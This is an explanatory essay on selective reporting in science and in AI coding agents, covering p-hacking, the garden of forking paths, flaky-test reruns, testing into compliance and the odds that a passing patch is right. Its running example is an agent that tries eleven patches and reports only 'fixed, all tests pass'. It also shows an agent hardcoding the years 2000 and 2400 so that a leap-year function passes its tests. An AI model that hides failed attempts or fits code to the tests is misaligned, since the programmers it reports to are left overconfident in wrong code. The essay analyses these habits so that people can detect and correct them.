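# Garden of forking paths: when AI agents try many times and report only the success

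## How selective reporting weakens evidence, in science and in agents' work

Selective reporting means running several tests or analyses and reporting only some of them, usually the ones that came out well. Behavioural scientists have worried about it since at least the 1950s because it can make chance results look like discoveries. The same worry now applies to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, running commands or code and reacting to the results. An agent can try a dozen repairs to a program, or a hundred analyses of a dataset, and report only one. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013), named after a Borges story, describes a less obvious form of the problem, in which an analyst runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

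Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent writes in its final report, "fixed, all tests pass." That is true, but this was the agent's eleventh attempt. The first ten failed the project's test suite, and the agent left them out of the report.

The pass should reassure the programmer less if the patch was the agent's eleventh than if the same code had been its first. A test suite checks only some of the ways a program can go wrong, so a wrong patch will occasionally pass. By submitting new patches until one passed, the agent had eleven chances to pass by luck instead of one. The ten earlier patches are undisclosed retries, meaning attempts (or repeated runs of a check) that the final report leaves out.

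Eleven attempts is more than usual. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step that several coding agents took on standard bug-fixing benchmarks, then ran each distinct patch against official tests hidden from the agents. In runs that reached a correct patch, the agents needed between 1.3 and 3.6 distinct patches on average, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the first edit was already correct in 38% to 82% of those runs. A typical success therefore takes a few attempts at most, though harder benchmarks require more.

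Not every failure in an agent's history counts as an attempt, which here means a candidate fix or analysis that the agent checks. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that failed eight times to run one test file because it kept using a command that could not find the right module. It then switched to the project's own test runner and passed all 31 tests. The eight failed runs did not check any candidate repair, so they gave a wrong repair no extra chance to pass.

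### Twenty analyses of noise

Statistics offers the cleanest version of the problem, because there the chance of being fooled on a single try is a known number.

A researcher who compares two groups usually starts from the null hypothesis that there is no real difference between them. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the model's other assumptions hold. A p-value of 0.03 means that, if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear 3% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p falls below 0.05.

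People often misread the p-value as the probability that the result is a fluke. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association warns against exactly that reading. The mistake is easy to make. Gelman and Loken introduce the p-value in nearly those words in *The Statistical Crisis in Science*, the 2014 magazine version of their paper.

Now take a dataset that is pure noise. One test has a 5% chance of coming out significant, since that is what the threshold means, and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the researcher runs a second, independent test, the chance that both find nothing is 0.95 × 0.95. For twenty independent tests it is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one of the twenty comes out significant is what remains:

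1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

In *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018) do this calculation for a laboratory that compares the activity of twenty genes in patients and healthy controls. The chance of at least one false positive rises to 99.4% with a hundred tests. With eleven, the number of attempts the agent made, it is 43%.

Suppose a researcher runs twenty analyses and reports only the best one, with p = 0.03. Nobody has falsified that number, but the reader will naturally take it to mean that one test, picked beforehand, would give so strong a result by luck 3% of the time. For independent tests, the best of twenty would do so about 46% of the time. Had the researcher disclosed the other nineteen, the reader could have demanded a stricter threshold, but a reader who doesn't know the count can't correct for it. Wasserstein and Lazar's statement includes the principle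 that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing at least how many analyses the researcher ran, which ones, and how the reported ones were chosen.

The 64% figure holds only if the tests are independent, and twenty analyses of one dataset rarely are. They share participants, measurements and noise, so they tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the figure. How much it falls depends on what the analyst varies.

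### Degrees of freedom, p-hacking and the file drawer

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions an analyst makes during a study: whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare, which variables to control for, and whether to combine or transform measures. Many of these decisions have no single right answer. In roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found that researchers who discarded reaction times as "too fast" had used different cutoffs, all of which could be defended to a referee: 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, the fastest 2.5%, or two standard deviations from the mean.

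Simmons and colleagues tested the effect of such freedom on simulated data. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers, with no real effect in them, for each of several imaginary researchers. The basic design had two groups of 20 observations. They counted how often at least one of the analyses open to the researcher came out significant.

| What the researcher feels free to do | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
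|---|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or none | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four combined | 60.7% | 21.5% |

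The first row shows that overlap between analyses lowers the false positive rate. Three independent tests would yield a false positive 14.3% of the time, while these three, which share most of their information, yield one 9.5% of the time. But the rate rises as freedoms are combined. A researcher who uses all four reaches 60.7%, close to the figure for twenty independent analyses, without appearing to search for a significant result. A stricter threshold only partly helps, since at p < 0.01 the same researcher still finds an effect in noise more than a fifth of the time.

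Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with a real experiment. They first reported that 20 undergraduates had listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track and then given their birth dates. The Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040), a difference the song could not have caused. Later in the article, they reported the study again with the details they had left out. They had tested 34 students and dropped a third song from the analysis. They had asked a dozen questions, including the students' political orientation and how much they would enjoy eating at a diner. They had checked for significance after every ten or so participants, without deciding beforehand when to stop. The result was significant only when they adjusted for the age of each student's father; without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

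Every sentence of the short version is true, as is "fixed, all tests pass." The song study is probably the closest parallel in the older literature to the agent's message, because the only problem with either account is what it leaves out.

The name "p-hacking" came later. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), looking back on their 2011 article, define it as running many analyses on one dataset and reporting only the significant ones, and say they first used the term in a 2014 paper. They did not think their colleagues were frauds. Researchers, themselves included, had thought dropping an inconvenient measure was wrong the way jaywalking is wrong, but the simulations persuaded them it was closer to robbing a bank. In the 2011 article, they attribute the behaviour to ambiguity and the desire for a significant result. When several choices are defensible, people convince themselves that the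 one that produces significance is right.

The file-drawer problem is older and concerns whole studies. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, notes that nobody can tell how many studies researchers have carried out but never reported. In the extreme case, journals contain the 5% of studies that reached significance by luck, while the other 95%, with null results, sit in file drawers. Each published study could be impeccable, with one analysis planned in advance and honestly described, and the literature would still be worthless. Rosenthal therefore calculated how many unreported null results it would take to overturn the conclusion from a set of findings. Simmons and colleagues concede that their remedy, fuller disclosure within each article, cannot expose unpublished studies.

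### Four routes to a significant result

By 2013, psychologists had terms for trying many analyses and reporting one, such as "fishing" and "p-hacking." Gelman and Loken thought this vocabulary was causing a misunderstanding. The terms suggest a researcher who runs one analysis after another until one produces a finding, so researchers who knew they had not done this concluded that the criticism did not apply to them.

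Gelman and Loken write *y* for the data, *T* for the test statistic (the number a test computes from the data), and φ for the choices about exclusions, codings, control variables and comparisons. They use this notation to distinguish four procedures.

1. **One fixed test**, *T*(*y*). There is a single statistic to compute, and the researcher computes it.
2. **A test chosen in advance**, *T*(*y*; φ). Many analyses were possible, but the researcher settled on φ and registered it beforehand.
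3. **A single test whose form depends on the data**, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). The researcher runs one analysis, but would have run another had the data come out differently.
4. **Many tests with the best reported**, *T*(*y*; φⱼ) for *j* = 1 to *J*. The researcher runs *J* analyses and presents the most favourable.

They claim that researchers mostly follow the third procedure. When critics point this out, researchers think they are being accused of the fourth and respond as if they had followed the second.

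The third procedure is the hardest to notice, and Gelman and Loken explain it with an invented study. A researcher gives Democrats and Republicans a short mathematics test, worded in terms of either health care or the military. The theory is that context matters, so Democrats should do better on the health-care version and Republicans on the military one. If this pattern appears only among men, the researcher can reason that men might be more ideological. If it appears only among women, they might be more sensitive to context. It might also appear only among men interviewed by a woman, or only in the health-care version, which makes sense when health care is in the news. The survey records party allegiance on a seven-point scale, so the researcher must also decide who counts as a Democrat and what to do with independents. The theory can therefore be tested in many ways, and after the researcher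 looks at the data, one of them will seem the obvious choice.

Tests that nobody ran matter because a p-value is a statement about what would have happened with other data. Suppose, in a simplified version of the study, that the context has no effect on anyone and the sample has as many men as women. The researcher looks at the averages, notices which sex shows the clearer gap, thinks of a reason, and tests only that sex. This single test comes out significant whenever a test of either group would have, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly double the nominal 5%. A colleague who tested both groups and reported the better result would have exactly the same error rate. Choices about the interviewers, the seven-point scale and the independents raise the rate further, even though only one test is reported.

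A data-dependent choice weakens the evidence more when it depends more closely on the result. If the researcher had picked the group for a reason unrelated to the size of the gap, such as incomplete records for one sex, the 5% figure would still be correct.

Gelman and Loken consider three replies from a researcher accused of letting the data shape the analysis. They hope the researcher will concede that it did, and that the evidence is much weaker than the researcher had presumed. The researcher might instead insist that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken find this implausible, partly because similar studies make different analysis choices. In 2013 one team reported that women near peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink, and counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile. The same year, in the same journal, another team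 reported effects of fertility on voting; it compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the remaining days. Each team found a significant result with its own rule, and neither had registered its rule in advance. The researcher could also admit that the analysis depended on the data, but maintain that a paper should report whatever was found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, and say that their own best hypotheses came from looking at data. But a researcher who gives this reply can't also use the p-value to claim that so strong a result would arise by luck less than 5% of the time.

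### The same four procedures in an agent's work

For an agent, the equivalent of the significance test is the check that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. In the running example, the check is the project's test suite. The equivalent of the 5% is the false pass rate, the probability that a wrong attempt passes the check. A statistician sets the 5% deliberately, but nobody knows the false pass rate of most test suites.

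| Procedure | A researcher | An agent |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed test | Runs the only analysis the question allows | Makes the one change the task dictates, such as renaming a function, and runs the tests once |
| A test chosen in advance | Registers the analysis, then looks at the data | Commits to a repair or an analysis plan before seeing any results, then runs the check once |
| A single test shaped by the data | Looks at the data, then runs the analysis that seems to fit | Reads an error message or a first plot, then produces one repair or one model to suit |
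| Many tests, best reported | Runs twenty analyses and publishes one | Tries eleven patches and reports the one that passed |

Agents seldom follow the first two procedures unless somebody makes them. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes current data-analysis agents as planning, executing code, inspecting the intermediate results and revising. That loop is what makes them useful, but it amounts to at least the third procedure. Suppose a test expects the answer 7 and the program returns 6. An agent that sees this, adds one in the right place and passes on its first attempt has hidden nothing. But it chose the repair to fit that output, and it would have made a different repair if a different test had failed. The pass is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a patch written before anyone ran the test.

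The agent with eleven patches is following the fourth procedure, because it tries patch after patch until one passes and reports that one. The title of Gelman and Loken's paper can mislead here, since they were concerned with the third procedure. They saw no reason to think that scientists regularly follow the fourth, and in the magazine version they wrote that it would take a highly unscrupulous researcher to run test after test in search of significance. An agent can do this without being unscrupulous. People also debug software by retrying until the tests pass, and retrying takes an agent little time and money. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) describe an agent run that fitted a hundred statistical models to a dataset and chose one to report, which they say cost about $1.68 and took roughly 15 minutes.

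The fourth procedure, running many tests and reporting the best, is also a separate fault from the file drawer, although the running example contains both. An agent could try eleven patches and write "the eleventh attempt passes; the first ten failed the date-parsing tests." It would still be reporting the best of many tests, but the programmer could discount the pass or read the patch with more suspicion. Leaving out the ten failures adds the file drawer. Whole runs can also go unreported. If a programmer starts five agents on the same bug and forwards the work of the one that succeeded, that agent's report may truthfully describe a single attempt, and the colleague who receives it has no way to know about the other four.

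A report can include every attempt and still omit some of the analysis choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "silent decision" for a choice that is in an agent's code but not in its write-up, such as a filter that removes some of the respondents. Readers who see only the write-up don't know the filter exists, so they cannot ask whether the agent added it in response to the data.

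The analogy fits code less well than data analysis. Gelman and Loken's researcher tests one hypothesis in different ways, whereas a debugging agent tries different patches against the same test suite. Its eleven attempts are therefore more like the laboratory's twenty genes than like twenty analyses of one question. An agent also learns from its failures, so its eleventh patch, unlike a lucky draw from noise, may well be better than its first.

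There is little evidence on how often agents hide their failures. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on errors in articles written by AI research agents, cites two case studies from 2026 in which agents appear to have reported results selectively rather than invented them. Two case studies are too few to estimate a rate, and there is at least one counterexample. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two research projects. Seven of eleven survey respondents expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick, but when the investigators went through the code and the raw model calls, they found that the agents had started with more marketable claims and steadily dropped them in favour of negative results.

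## How retries change the chance that a passing result is wrong

When a test fails, an agent can rerun it on the same patch or write a new patch and test that. Either way, it may end up reporting that "all tests pass." Rerunning the same patch until it passes can make that result almost worthless as evidence that the patch is correct. Writing new patches weakens the evidence less, by an amount that depends on how much the programmer knows about the difficulty of the task.

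### Running the same patch again

Suppose a patch contains an intermittent bug. Two parts of the program sometimes write to the same file at the same moment, and this makes the test fail in 60% of runs. A single run then passes with probability 40%. An agent that runs the test up to five times, stopping at the first pass, will get its pass unless all five runs fail:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

A stricter agent, which accepts the patch only if all five runs pass, will accept it with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If either agent accepts the patch, it can truthfully write that the tests passed.

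To see how much the programmer learns from each, suppose they initially think the patch is equally likely to be sound or to contain this bug, and that a sound patch always passes.

| Result | Chance of this result if the patch has the bug | Chance that the patch is sound, given this result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a single run | 40% | 71% |
| Passes at least one of five runs | 92% | 52% |
| Passes all five runs | 1% | 99% |

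Rerunning the tests until they pass raises the programmer's confidence that the patch is correct only from 50% to 52%, because nearly every buggy patch of this kind would also have passed.

This version of the example leaves out the reason people rerun tests, which is that a test can fail even when the code is sound. One failure therefore doesn't prove that a patch has a bug. Programmers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same version of a program. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, studied such tests in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. One of them checks that printing an oversized graphic doesn't crash the browser. In one build it timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 seconds on the next run. The developers found that the test requests a huge amount of memory,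 which intermittently crashes the graphics process.

Flakiness is common enough that rerunning is a sensible first reaction to a failure. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) collected about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects. (A build is an automatic run that typically compiles a project and tests it.) They excluded builds that ran again only because a maintainer had to approve them, which left 52,610 that developers had chosen to rerun. In 68% of these, some part of the build both failed and succeeded on unchanged code. Nearly three in ten of the builds that changed needed more than one rerun, and the maximum was 20. The 68% doesn't apply to failures in general, since developers rerun the builds they already suspect are flaky. But *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a similar figure from Google that doesn't depend on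 what developers suspect. There, 84% of the tests that went from passing to failing after a code change did so because of flakiness.

Suppose the test in the example is also flaky, so that sound code fails it 10% of the time and code with the bug fails it 60% of the time. The test fails once and then passes. Sound code produces that sequence with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and buggy code with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A programmer who began 50% confident that the code is sound and sees both results should drop to 27%. A programmer who sees only "all tests pass" and assumes a single run will rise to 69%, so leaving out the failure makes them more confident in the code when they should be less confident.

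Many projects rerun failed tests automatically. When a Chromium test fails, the project's build system runs it up to five more times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and lets the build through; otherwise the build fails. A bug that makes a test fail in 60% of runs would get through about 95% of the time. The flaky label records that the test failed, so a developer can still investigate, but an agent that reports only "all tests pass" leaves out the earlier failures.

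These calculations assume that the runs are independent. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that flaky tests often fail in clusters, in the same run of the test suite and from the same root cause, so six failures in one run may come from a single network problem. Separate runs could also be linked. If a bug appears only when the machine is busy, and the machine stays busy for ten minutes, five quick reruns will tend to agree. If they always agree, the chance of at least one pass (92%) and the chance of five passes (1%) both become 40%. Five passes in a row are most convincing when the runs take place at different times or on different machines.

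### How often agents rerun tests

Agents often rerun tests, but seldom to get a lucky pass. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, the source of the earlier example of eight failed runs with the wrong command, reports that agents repeated identical tests without changing the patch in 50% to 83% of tasks, across four combinations of agent and model. The most repetitive combination did so more than five times per task. The researchers found three common causes: the agents did not know how the project ran its tests, had lost part of the output and wanted to see it again, or were stuck and kept returning to the same diagnosis. Even so, an agent that reruns a flaky test to recover lost output may well see it pass by chance the second time.

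The same researchers gave agents a short set of written working principles, including one to rerun tests only when the code had changed or new evidence justified it. Repeated runs fell in six of eight comparisons, by at most 39%, and rose in the other two.

Agents also keep testing after a pass. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, gave four leading models 48 small tasks in real code repositories. When the instructions did not specify how much testing to do, the models did more than the task required in 64% to 98% of runs. They repeated a test that had just passed, ran tests outside the requested scope, or added checks of their own. When the instructions did specify it, they did so in 3% to 21% of runs. Luo and colleagues treat the extra checks as waste, because runs with them succeeded no more often than runs without. But unlike a rerun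 after a failure, a rerun after a pass strengthens the evidence about a patch if the agent reports whatever it finds, because it can expose an intermittent bug that the first run missed.

### Testing into compliance

Drug manufacturers faced this problem long before coding agents did, and a court had to decide how much weight to give a passing retest. A manufacturer tests samples from each batch before releasing it. A typical specification requires 90% to 110% of the labelled amount of active ingredient. If a sample comes out at 89%, either the batch is bad or the laboratory made a mistake, and the manufacturer would much prefer the second explanation.

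In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (Wolin, 1993), the government argued that Barr should reject any batch with a failing result its laboratory could not explain. Barr used a more lenient rule for chemical tests. When its laboratory could not explain a failure, two other analysts retested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the specification.

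Judge Wolin rejected the government's rule as too extreme, since it would condemn a batch because of one bad tablet in a million, and Barr's rule as too lax. He ordered the recall of one painkiller batch after finding a "sixty-six percent chance" of a true pass inadequate. The ruling requires the laboratory to start investigating before it retests, and to decide beforehand when retesting will end. Enough passing retests can outweigh an unexplained failure. Drawing on an FDA inspector's testimony, the judge wrote that three passes out of four or five out of six would not be enough, but that seven out of eight possibly would be.

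The software example illustrates why the proportion matters. It again assumes that sound code fails 10% of runs, buggy code fails 60%, and the programmer initially sees a 50% chance that the code is buggy.

| Full record of the runs | Chance that the patch is sound |
|---|---|
| One failure, then two passes | 46% |
| One failure, then three passes | 65% |
| One failure, then five passes | 91% |
| One failure, then seven passes | 98% |

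After two passing retests, which was Barr's standard, the programmer is slightly less confident than before any test ran. The failure rates are invented, so the good match with the judge's numbers is partly luck. With a less flaky test, it would take more passes to outweigh one failure.

The US Food and Drug Administration currently gives similar advice in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). The guidance rejects as unscientific "testing into compliance", which means testing repeatedly until a result passes and then disregarding the failures without scientific justification. It says firms should set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand, keep to it whatever the results, and report every result. They may invalidate a failing result only if they have observed and documented an event that could reasonably have caused it,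 such as a faulty instrument or a spilled solution. The guidance is not legally binding, but it explains how the agency interprets regulations that are.

A firm may conclude that retests outweigh a failing result, but it may not discard the failure. In one example from the guidance, the first result is 89.5%, just below the limit, and seven retests of the same sample all come out close to 99%. The laboratory finds no error and the production records look normal. The firm might then reasonably release the batch, but it has to keep the 89.5% on the record and give it full consideration. FDA also warns against averaging a failure with its retests. Results of 80, 85 and 105 average 90, which meets the specification, but the individual results show that something is wrong with either the drug or the test.

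A history in the trade journal BioPharm International criticizes the ruling, saying that "peculiar judicial conclusions," followed by the FDA's own actions, turned a minor quality-control issue into a major one. But it too describes testing a batch until one sample passes as the worst abuse of statistics in the field.

One batch in the Barr case resembles a program with an intermittent bug more closely than the others. Barr tested ten tablets of aspirin with codeine for the right dose, and one had only 64.8% of the codeine it should have had. The company ran fifty more tests, all of which passed, and released the batch. The judge ordered a recall. If a laboratory measures one well-mixed sample twice and gets a pass and a failure, one result is probably wrong. But if it measures different tablets, both results can be correct, because an unevenly mixed batch contains good tablets and bad ones.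 Similarly, a bug that appears in one run out of fifty will stay hidden through fifty consecutive runs 36% of the time, so a long series of passes does not show that the original failure was a false alarm.

The requirement for a documented cause also matters when a programmer, or an agent, dismisses a failure by saying that the test is flaky. That describes the test's history and doesn't explain the failure at hand. Haben and colleagues examined the risk of relying on such descriptions, using 10,000 consecutive builds of Chromium. Tests that had been flaky at some point caught more than a third of the real faults that the tests found. When the researchers applied an established method for predicting which tests are flaky, its predictions were 99.2% precise, yet it would have dismissed about 76% of the failures caused by real faults. Precision can be that high because false alarms vastly outnumber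 real faults, so a method can dismiss most of the faults and still be right nearly every time it labels something flaky. The study probably understates the problem, because it counts a failure as a real fault only if it persists through every rerun, which puts most intermittent bugs among the false alarms.

### Writing a new patch each time

Now suppose the agent never reruns a failed patch. It writes a new one, tests it once, and continues until a patch passes. Let *p* be the probability that any one attempt is right. Assume that right attempts always pass and that wrong attempts pass with probability β, the false pass rate. Assume also that the attempts are independent, which is not true of an agent that learns from its failures. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

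- It is right and passes, with probability *p*.
- It is wrong but passes, with probability (1 − *p*)β.
- It is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − β).

If the first pass comes on attempt *k*, then the previous *k* − 1 attempts were all wrong and all failed. The probability of reaching attempt *k* and passing with a right answer is

[(1 − *p*)(1 − β)]^(*k* − 1) × *p*

and the probability of reaching attempt *k* and passing with a wrong answer is

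[(1 − *p*)(1 − β)]^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *p*)β

To find the chance that the pass is right, divide the first expression by the sum of the two. The long factor in square brackets appears in every term, so it cancels:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)β)

In this calculation, the chance that a passing result is right does not depend on how many attempts it took. If half of all attempts are right, every right attempt passes, and a tenth of wrong attempts pass, then a pass on the first attempt or the fiftieth is right with probability 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%.

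This is consistent with the earlier warning that eleven attempts give a wrong patch eleven chances to pass by luck, because they also give the agent eleven chances to find a right patch, and both kinds of pass become more likely in the same proportion. But the researcher who ran twenty analyses of pure noise had no real effect to find, so *p* was zero and every significant result was false. Similarly, if a task is beyond an agent's ability and β is 10%, eleven attempts will produce a pass 69% of the time, and that pass will always be wrong.

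In the formula, rerunning the same patch does more harm than trying a new one because reruns raise β, while a new patch is checked the same way and leaves β unchanged. If every wrong patch contains the intermittent bug from the earlier example, β is 0.4 with one run per patch and 0.92 with up to five. With *p* at 0.5, this increase lowers the chance that a passing patch is right from 71% to 52%, as in the first table. An agent that writes several patches and runs each until it passes therefore weakens the check on every attempt.

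### When nobody knows how hard the task is

The count dropped out because the calculation took *p* as known. A programmer who gives an agent a bug usually doesn't know whether the agent will find it easy or nearly impossible. In that case, a string of failures suggests that the task is hard.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, an agent is right on 50% of its attempts at half the tasks and 2% of its attempts at the other half. The false pass rate is 10% for every task, and nobody can tell the two kinds of task apart beforehand.

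On its first attempt at the 500 easy tasks, the agent writes 250 right patches, which all pass, and 250 wrong ones, of which 25 pass. On the 500 hard tasks, it writes 10 right patches, which all pass, and 490 wrong ones, of which 49 pass. In total, 334 patches pass, and 260 of them (78%) are right.

The agent then retries the 666 remaining tasks, of which 225 are easy and 441 are hard. Each further round removes most of the remaining easy tasks but few of the hard ones. By the tenth attempt, on average less than one easy task and about 162 hard ones remain. About 19 tasks pass in that round, and between 3 and 4 of them (18%) are right.

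| Attempt on which the first pass comes | Tasks passing | Of which right | Chance that the pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 334 | 260 | 78% |
| Second | 176 | 121 | 69% |
| Third | 102 | 58 | 57% |
| Fifth | 47 | 16 | 35% |
| Tenth | 19 | 3.4 | 18% |
| Any attempt, with no limit | 1,000 | 539 | 54% |

The last row is for a reader who knows that the agent retries until it passes, but not how many attempts it needed. Every task eventually passes. By the formula, 91% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones end with a correct patch, for an average of 54%. If the agent gives up after ten attempts, 60% of the passing patches are correct, because some of the hard tasks never pass.

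So the same message, "fixed, all tests pass," can mean a 78% or an 18% chance that the patch is right. A programmer who assumes it describes a first attempt will be far too confident if it describes a later one. In the running example, the pass came on the eleventh attempt, so the chance in this model is 17%. The same arithmetic applies when five independent agents start on the same bug. If exactly one passes, its patch has a 35% chance of being right, the same as if a single agent had passed on its fifth attempt. A colleague who sees only the successful run would estimate 78%.

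Retrying is still useful because it raises the number of right patches from 260 to 539. But it also raises the number of wrong patches that pass from 74 to 461. If the agent hides how many attempts each patch took, the programmer can't tell which patches need a closer look.

How much the number of attempts matters depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. On its first attempts the agent is right 26% of the time overall. If it were right 26% of the time on every task, a passing result would be right with probability 78% whichever attempt produced it, and the number of attempts would again be irrelevant. Real projects presumably fall somewhere between this case and the one in the table. Cim and colleagues found that a typical success takes only a few attempts, so most reported fixes are likely to belong near the top of the table. However, the hardest bugs, where programmers most want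 help, are likely to fall further down.

Better tests make a pass more likely to be right in every row. If only 1% of wrong patches pass instead of 10%, a pass on the first attempt is right 97% of the time, a pass on the tenth 68%, and a pass after an unknown number of attempts 83%. If no wrong attempt can pass, as when software checks a mathematical proof, β is zero and the number of attempts no longer matters.

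### The ceiling on repeated sampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that imperfect tests limit how far retrying can make up for a weak model. Many researchers in 2024 hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive model's first answer by generating hundreds of programs and using unit tests (small tests of individual functions) to pick one that worked. With unlimited attempts the model will always find a program that passes, but the proportion of passing programs that are right cannot rise above a limit set by the tests. In the example of the 1,000 tasks, that limit is 54%. A stronger agent that gets 60% of the tasks right on its first attempt will beat the weaker one however many times the weaker one tries.

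Stroebl and colleagues used two standard collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each comes with a modest set of tests, and other researchers had written much more thorough tests for the same problems. Stroebl and colleagues had models of varying ability write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem. They kept the programs that passed the original tests, then ran those against the thorough ones. A program that passed the first set and failed the second was a wrong answer that an ordinary check would have accepted. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

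Weaker models had a larger share of wrong answers among the programs that passed. The relationship was roughly linear across several model families, on both collections. The formula predicts this general pattern, because when *p* is small, wrong programs make up more of those that pass. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the problems less well, and so write fragile programs that happen to fit the tests. Many of the weaker models had ceilings below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, so even unlimited retries would not have let them match it.

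They then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does harm. They gave each right answer a value of 1 and each accepted wrong answer a penalty between 0 and 8, then measured the average reward for every limit up to 200 attempts. They did not count computing time against the reward. With no penalty, more attempts are always better. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning that the model was not worth using.

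The table of 1,000 tasks shows the same pattern. Another attempt is worth making only if the right patches it adds do more good than the wrong ones do harm. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop after three attempts, because the chance that a pass is right falls to 45% on the fourth. If a wrong patch does twice as much harm, the agent should stop after two. At four times the harm, even a first attempt isn't worth making, because a pass would have to be right more than 80% of the time and is right only 78% of the time.

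Stroebl and colleagues also observed the effect of unknown difficulty in real data. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. This surprised them at first, because each program was a fresh sample, generated without information about earlier failures. The share rose because the models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard problems, where wrong answers are more common. The rise was steep for one Llama model and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

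These numbers come from 2024 models solving short exercises, and current agents work on much larger programs. The effect also came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests, so a project with a thorough test suite would have a higher ceiling. But the argument for a ceiling applies whenever some wrong answers can pass the tests, as they can in most real projects.

In the study, accepted programs that were wrong also tended to be worse written. They broke the requested naming conventions more often and did worse on the other measures of readability. A programmer who doesn't know how many attempts an agent made can therefore get some evidence from reading the patch that the test result doesn't provide.

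Stroebl and colleagues relied on tests written by people and left open what happens when models write the tests, as agents now often do. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests written by agents and by people in open-source projects. An automatic scan flagged the agents' tests as potentially flaky about 1.4 times as often, and those tests relied more on random values and on reading and writing files. The scan looks for suspicious patterns in the code and doesn't prove that a test is flaky, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. If agents' tests are in fact flakier, agents that write their own will see more failures on sound code and have more good reasons to rerun a failed test.

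## Repairs guided by the tests they must pass

When a patch fails, a coding agent usually reads which test failed, what value the test expected and what the program returned, then changes the code to remove that failure. The next patch is then more likely to be right, but if it is wrong, it is also more likely to pass, because the agent has fitted it to the tests that should expose its mistakes. The calculations so far left out this rise in false passes because they gave every patch the same false pass rate.

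Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognizes leap years. Every fourth year is a leap year, except for century years, which are leap years only if they divide by 400. The project has four tests: 2024 and 2000 are leap years, while 2023 and 1900 are not. An agent that reacts to one failure at a time might write this sequence, in which `%` gives the remainder after division:

```python
# Attempt 1: fails the test for 1900
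return year % 4 == 0

# Attempt 2: passes 1900, but now fails the test for 2000
return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0

# Attempt 3: passes all four tests
return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year == 2000)
```

The third attempt is wrong for 1600 and 2400. If the programmer notices and adds a test for 2400, the agent can do the same thing again:

```python
# Attempt 4: passes all five tests
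return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year in (2000, 2400))
```

This is still wrong for 1600. The right condition is `year % 400 == 0`, and an agent that had never seen the test for 2000 would have had no reason to single out that year. Current agents know the leap-year rule without tests, but they may have only the request and the visible tests from which to learn the exceptions in one company's refund policy.

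By the earlier formula, if half of all attempts are right and 10% of wrong attempts pass, a passing patch is right 91% of the time. If feedback from failures raises the false pass rate to 30%, the figure falls to 77%, and at 60% it falls to 63%. Better attempts can make up for this, but with a false pass rate of 30%, three quarters of attempts would have to be right to bring the figure back to 91%.

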